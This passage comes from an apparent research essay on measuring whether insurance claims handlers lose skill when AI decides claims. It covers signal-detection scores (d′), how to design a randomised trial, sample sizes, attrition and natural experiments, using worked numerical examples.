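where *Y*₁ is a person's unaided performance some time after AI took over her work, and *Y*₀ is what it would have been by then if she had kept the work. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers have to compare groups, preferably ones they formed at random. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines almost the same quantity for AI-assisted decisions. It calls a negative value deskilling, and describes how to measure deskilling rigorously as an open question.

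A negative skill effect can reflect lost skill, missed improvement, or both. Suppose experienced handlers find 80 percent of errors at the start. A year later, those whose claims went to the AI find 74 percent, and those who kept deciding claims find 82 percent. The skill effect is −8 points, of which 6 are deskilling and 2 are missed improvement. Now suppose trainees start at 40 percent and reach 60 percent if the AI decides claims, or 75 percent if they decide claims themselves. The effect is −15 points, but both groups improved, so this is failure to acquire skill.

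The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In an invented example from Trattner, people judge whether statements are true some time after a period of practice. Those who practised with AI get 70 percent right, as do those who practised without it, while those who did not practise get 60 percent. Practising with AI was therefore as good as practising without it and 10 points better than not practising. For an insurer whose AI now settles the simple claims, the relevant comparison is with handlers who still settle such claims themselves.

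### What usage data leave out

Fan describes a "stock–formation gap" in the data on AI. Companies can see people using the skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. The largest source he discusses draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant. It records which tasks people brought, how they worked with the assistant and what it produced. Measuring a change in someone's skill requires comparing what she could do unaided at the start with what she can do unaided later, and these data contain neither measurement. Experiments do measure the change, but those Fan reviews on general-purpose assistants had at most about a thousand participants. The conversations also mostly concern AI-assisted work, and when AI decides autonomously there may be no conversation to study.

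People's performance with AI isn't a reliable measure of their skill without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final unaided speed from their speed during the phase when some participants could buy AI hints. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used hints, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. An insurer that judged its claims handlers by their work with AI would probably make a similar mistake.

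Counting how often people use AI is no better, since the number of hints did not predict how much anyone's skill changed. Greengrass also points out that demanding cases are likely to involve more AI support, so a doctor who used it often and later did badly may simply have had harder patients.

Job titles are even less useful for measuring expertise. Fan compared AI use with educational requirements across 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 percent in occupations that require a degree and below 1 percent in those that require little preparation. This shows where people use AI but not how experienced they are, because a title such as "claims handler" covers both a trainee and someone with twenty years' experience.

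Surveys measure what people believe about their skills. Hümmer and colleagues relied partly on participants' reported confidence and partly on their growing use of AI to infer that skills had eroded. But people may use AI more without getting worse at the task, and their confidence may fall because they have become more realistic about their abilities.

Even a test taken without AI can mislead if it differs in other ways from the work it is compared with. Fan reanalysed data on 181 students who scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so he could not attribute the gap to AI.

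### A test with known answers

Gan and Gan propose a test for reviewers that works the same way whether a person or an AI system made the original decision. The organisation first specifies the error that matters, such as paying for an illness that began before the insurance policy did, and the information reviewers would still have if their automated checker failed. It then gives them new cases for which independent experts have established the right answer.

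At an error rate of 2 percent, the insurer would have to check about 5,000 real claims to find 100 wrong ones. Planting errors in claims that experts have confirmed as sound is quicker, but it tests only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

Reviewers judge some cases with the checker and others without it. The insurer counts false alarms as well as hits, because a reviewer who rejected every claim would find every error. The sensitivity index combines the two:

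*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Suppose a reviewer without the checker finds 50 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound claims. Since *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, her *d*′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who guessed would flag faulty and sound claims at the same rate and score 0.

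A colleague who finds 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound claims has a *d*′ of 0.842 + 0.842 = 1.68. She is barely better at telling faulty claims from sound ones, and finds more errors mainly because she is more willing to flag claims. Similarly, reviewers who become more lenient after their organisation adopts an AI system will find fewer errors even if they can recognise errors as well as before.

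With the checker, the reviewer in Gan and Gan's example finds 91.1 percent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, which gives a *d*′ of 2.993. In their model the squares of *d*′ add up, so the checker contributes 2.993² − 1.645² = 6.25. The insurer can compare this with the checker's own score on the same cases. If the checker scored 9 by itself, reviewers would be getting only about two thirds of its value. They might be noticing the same things as the checker, or deferring to it when it is wrong. (If the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", that lost detail would explain some of the difference.)

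The cases should also resemble those that people would face in a real failure, which may be less familiar than ordinary claims.

### The limits of a single test

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d*′ in this example is about 0.25, so the 95 percent interval around 1.645 runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, those limits correspond to finding 31 and 69 percent of errors.

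If the reviewer stopped practising and lost 15 percent of her trained skill per period, as in Gan and Gan's simulation, her *d*′ would fall from 1.645 to 1.53 after one period, and she would find 45 percent of errors instead of 50. The fall of 0.12 is about half the standard error, so a single retest could easily miss it or show an improvement.

Adding sound cases reduces the standard error most, because the test produces few false alarms. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. The insurer can also average the results of many reviewers. If everyone lost the same amount of expertise, testing about 70 reviewers twice with the original 200 cases would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss. But at six minutes a case, each test would take each reviewer 20 hours.

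### How fast skill fades

Repeated tests can show how much skill survives from one period to the next. Gan and Gan use the equation

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *qy*ₜ + *u*ₜ,

where *y* is a reviewer's skill, measured as her unaided *d*′² minus that of untrained people. The share that survives is *q*, and *u* is what practice and training add. A researcher can estimate *q* by regressing each person's later score on her earlier score and on records of her practice.

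Errors in the earlier score bias this estimate towards zero. Suppose nobody practises and everyone really keeps 85 percent of her skill. True skill varies between reviewers with a variance of 1, and test error adds a variance of 0.65. The regression then gives, on average,

0.85 × 1/(1 + 0.65) = 0.52.

The insurer would conclude that its reviewers lose almost half their skill each period, but they actually lose 15 percent. Some reviewers with the highest first scores were lucky, and their luck does not carry over to the next test.

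Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of the first test separately. Luck on one half is independent of luck on the other, so the covariance between the two scores reflects skill. The researcher divides the covariance between the later score and one half by the covariance between the two halves. In the example, this gives 0.85/1, which is the correct answer. If the tests are two periods apart, the same method gives *q*², or 0.72.

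The records of practice have to be accurate too. If the better reviewers also practise more and nobody records the extra practice, their skill will seem to last longer than it does.

### A trial of speed and skill together

The insurer in the example has 13 reviewers, so a trial would need a much larger insurer or several that cooperate. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams to five groups, because colleagues share a queue and discuss their cases. In the two groups with review, the AI would produce a decision with a protected record, and a handler would have to approve the decision before payment. In the two groups with practice, handlers would spend half an hour a day deciding old claims with the AI's answer hidden. Handlers with spare time would do office work that does not involve assessing claims.

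Every group takes the same unaided test at the start and after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The last column shows invented results for groups that all started with a *d*′ of 2.5, which means finding about 80 percent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Group | Who decides simple claims | Record and review | Daily practice | *d*′ after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Handlers, without AI | No | No | 2.5 |
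| AI only | AI | No | No | 1.9 |
| Review | Handlers, after seeing the AI's decision | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| Practice | AI | No | Yes | 2.3 |
| Review and practice | Handlers, after seeing the AI's decision | Yes | Yes | 2.3 |

Comparing "AI only" with "Manual" gives the effect of autonomous decisions on skill, here −0.6. Without the manual group, the trial could show which arrangement preserves more skill but not how much people lose by delegating.

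Comparing "Review" with "AI only" shows whether review preserves skill. In the example, review prevents only 0.1 of the 0.6 loss. If reviewers had stayed at 2.5, checking the AI's decisions would have been as good for their skill as making their own. Practice prevents 0.4 of the loss, and adding review to it makes no difference, so in this case review helps only people who have no better way to practise. In other cases, review could help people more if they also practise, because they might review more attentively and learn more from it.

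The same groups can be used to measure the effect on speed. The difference in end-to-end time between "Review" and "AI only" is the time that the record and the check add together. The difference between "Review and practice" and "Review" is the delay caused by taking reviewers off the queue for practice. If review added 16 minutes to each claim and preserved almost no skill, an insurer might still want it for the errors it catches, but could not justify it as training.

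In the review groups, a person approves each claim, so the decisions are AI-assisted. The findings about skill should largely apply to reviewers who check autonomous decisions after payment, because they read the same file and the same AI answer, although they might try less hard when the claim has already been paid.

The early tests are meant to detect a quick drop in attention, which is one possible explanation for the Polish colonoscopy results, and the later ones to detect slow forgetting. A test straight after AI use would show neither clearly. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave participants follow-up questions immediately after an AI-assisted task. It found modest benefits for less educated participants and no sign of harm. But the questions covered that same task, so the paper calls the result "carry over" rather than learning.

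### How many teams

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 in *d*′ between two groups, equivalent to finding 71 percent of errors instead of 80. After adjusting for starting scores, the standard deviation of reviewers' true skill is 0.4, and test error raises the total standard deviation to 0.47. Each group then needs about 39 people for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

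The required sample is larger when people work in teams. With five people to a team and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the correction factor is 1.4, so each group needs 55 people. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, 64 percent will remain after two years, so each group has to start with about 86 people, or 17 teams. The five groups together need about 430 people.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nine times as many. Fan similarly concludes that studies of students need to recruit thousands to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with only two or three teams per group could produce a result that looks precise but depends on one good team leader. Pairing teams with similar starting scores before randomising them would only slightly reduce this risk.

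### Leavers, effort and the tests themselves

A group can look less skilled after staff leave, even if nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose five reviewers score 3.1, 2.7, 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9, an average of 2.5. If the best one leaves because approving AI decisions bores her, the average falls to 2.35. Comparing each person's score with their own starting score avoids this mistake, but the skills of those who stay may change differently from the skills of those who leave. Trattner recommends reporting how many people each group lost and testing how much different assumptions about them would alter the result. The insurer could also test departing staff in their last week. It should separately report the skill of whole teams, including new staff, because those are the people it can draw on if the AI fails.

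If everyone took an easy set of test claims at the start and a hard one after a year, skill would appear to fall in every group. To avoid this, researchers can prepare five matched sets and rotate them, so that each set appears at every stage for some teams. New treatments and policy wording will also change the real work over two years. Some test cases should reflect these changes, while others stay comparable with the first test.

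People may also try less hard in a test than they would with real money at stake. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost their AI assistant skipped more problems, and a simple count of correct answers would make this look like lost skill. Paying for correct answers would help, as would seeding ordinary work with hidden errors on days when the checker is off. If a reviewer finds 80 percent of errors in a paid test but 60 percent in ordinary work, she has skill that she isn't using in ordinary work. The insurer would then have an attention problem, and its test results would overstate how well she would do in a real failure.

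The tests are also practice, so they could preserve much of the skill whose loss the trial is supposed to measure. Four tests of 200 cases in the first year take 80 hours, almost two thirds of the 125 hours that the practice groups get. Tests of 40 cases would take only 4 hours each, but each group would need about 85 people instead of the starting figure of 39. With only 20 sound cases per test, more than a third of reviewers would make no false alarms. Because *z*(0) is infinite, researchers would have to combine the answers of several people to calculate *d*′.

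Trattner suggests randomly excusing some participants from the intermediate test. If half of each team took only the first and last tests, comparing the two halves after 24 months would show how much the intermediate test had taught people. Nobody should learn the right answers until the trial is over.

The AI will probably change during a two-year trial. Freezing it would keep the groups comparable but might produce results about a system no longer in use. It seems better to update the AI on the same day in every group that has it and record each version. The trial would then estimate the effect of working with that series of systems. Researchers also need to check that handlers in the manual group do not use a chatbot on their own, because that would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

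### Outages, staggered rollouts and planned removal

Cheaper studies can use changes that happen anyway, such as outages. In the customer-support study, outages let researchers see people work without a tool they normally have. But Gan and Gan point out that a difficult task or a change in the system can cause both an outage and poor performance. *AI and jobs* (2025) adds that researchers who study such natural experiments often lack detailed data on how workers performed each task.

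People can also do worse when a tool is removed without having lost any skill. Trattner reports a study in which US adults judged health claims with AI advice. In the group that saw the AI's answer first, people were right 88.6 percent of the time with the AI and 69.2 percent after it was removed. The AI's help alone could explain a gap like that, and tiredness may have contributed because the cases without AI always came last.

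A staggered rollout is more informative. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and testing everyone without it. If a third of the insurer's teams got the AI in January, a third in July and the rest the following January, a test in December would compare almost a year of use with almost six months and none. All teams would take the test in the same month, so a change in the mix of claims would affect them equally. This adds little work if the insurer planned a gradual rollout anyway. But once the last teams have the AI, no team is left to compare with, and measuring the effect after 24 months would require some teams to wait two years.

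*Beyond Time Saved* proposes a non-randomised study of AI scribes, which draft medical notes. It would compare training programmes that adopt the software with similar ones that delay, and test trainees with the AI off, at entry and periodically afterwards. This would be easier to arrange than a randomised trial, but early adopters may also have keener teachers or better-prepared trainees, which could affect the results. Because the study would cover work that AI only assists with, it might understate what trainees fail to learn when AI does the whole task.

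Planned removal of the AI, as in the Norwegian colonoscopy study by Pedersen and colleagues, needs the fewest people because each person is compared with herself. But skill gained through ordinary experience could have hidden a loss in that study, and three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. A stronger study would include a group that never had the AI and would remove it from the others on random dates. Testing people in the first few days after removal and again a month later would show whether a loss faded without training.

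### Results that would count against deskilling

A result that is not statistically significant can still hide a loss, so Trattner recommends deciding in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. The insurer might set the limit at 0.2 in *d*′, the difference between finding 80 percent of errors and finding 74 percent. Suppose the "AI only" group ends up 0.05 below the manual group. If the 90 percent interval runs from −0.15 to 0.05, the trial has ruled out a loss that matters. If it runs from −0.35 to 0.25, the trial is inconclusive because a loss larger than 0.2 is still possible.

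Such a result would count against deskilling only if work records confirmed that the handlers had practised less. Gan and Gan say that stable skill despite less practice would suggest that skill in that task does not decline in the way they assume in their model. If the manual group declined as much as the others, harder test cases or falling effort would be a better explanation than AI. The case for deskilling would be strongest if people who delegated more lost more skill, and if the same pattern appeared at several insurers.

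Retraining could show what kind of loss it was. After the last test, the researchers could give a week of training to the "AI only" group, the manual group and some newcomers. Suppose *d*′ rises from 1.9 to 2.4 in the "AI only" group and from 2.5 to 2.6 in the manual group. The gap between the two groups has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2, so most of the loss was quick to repair. If newcomers needed six months to reach 2.4, the experienced handlers must have kept much of their skill. If the "AI only" group recovered before any training, that would suggest its members had been paying less attention rather than losing skill.

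How quickly handlers regain a skill also affects how much practice is worth paying for. At 40 euros an hour, a week of retraining costs 1,600 euros per handler, while half an hour of daily practice costs about 5,000 euros a year. If claims can wait a week, the insurer could let the skill fade and retrain handlers up to three times a year for less than the cost of daily practice, provided it noticed each time that the AI had failed.
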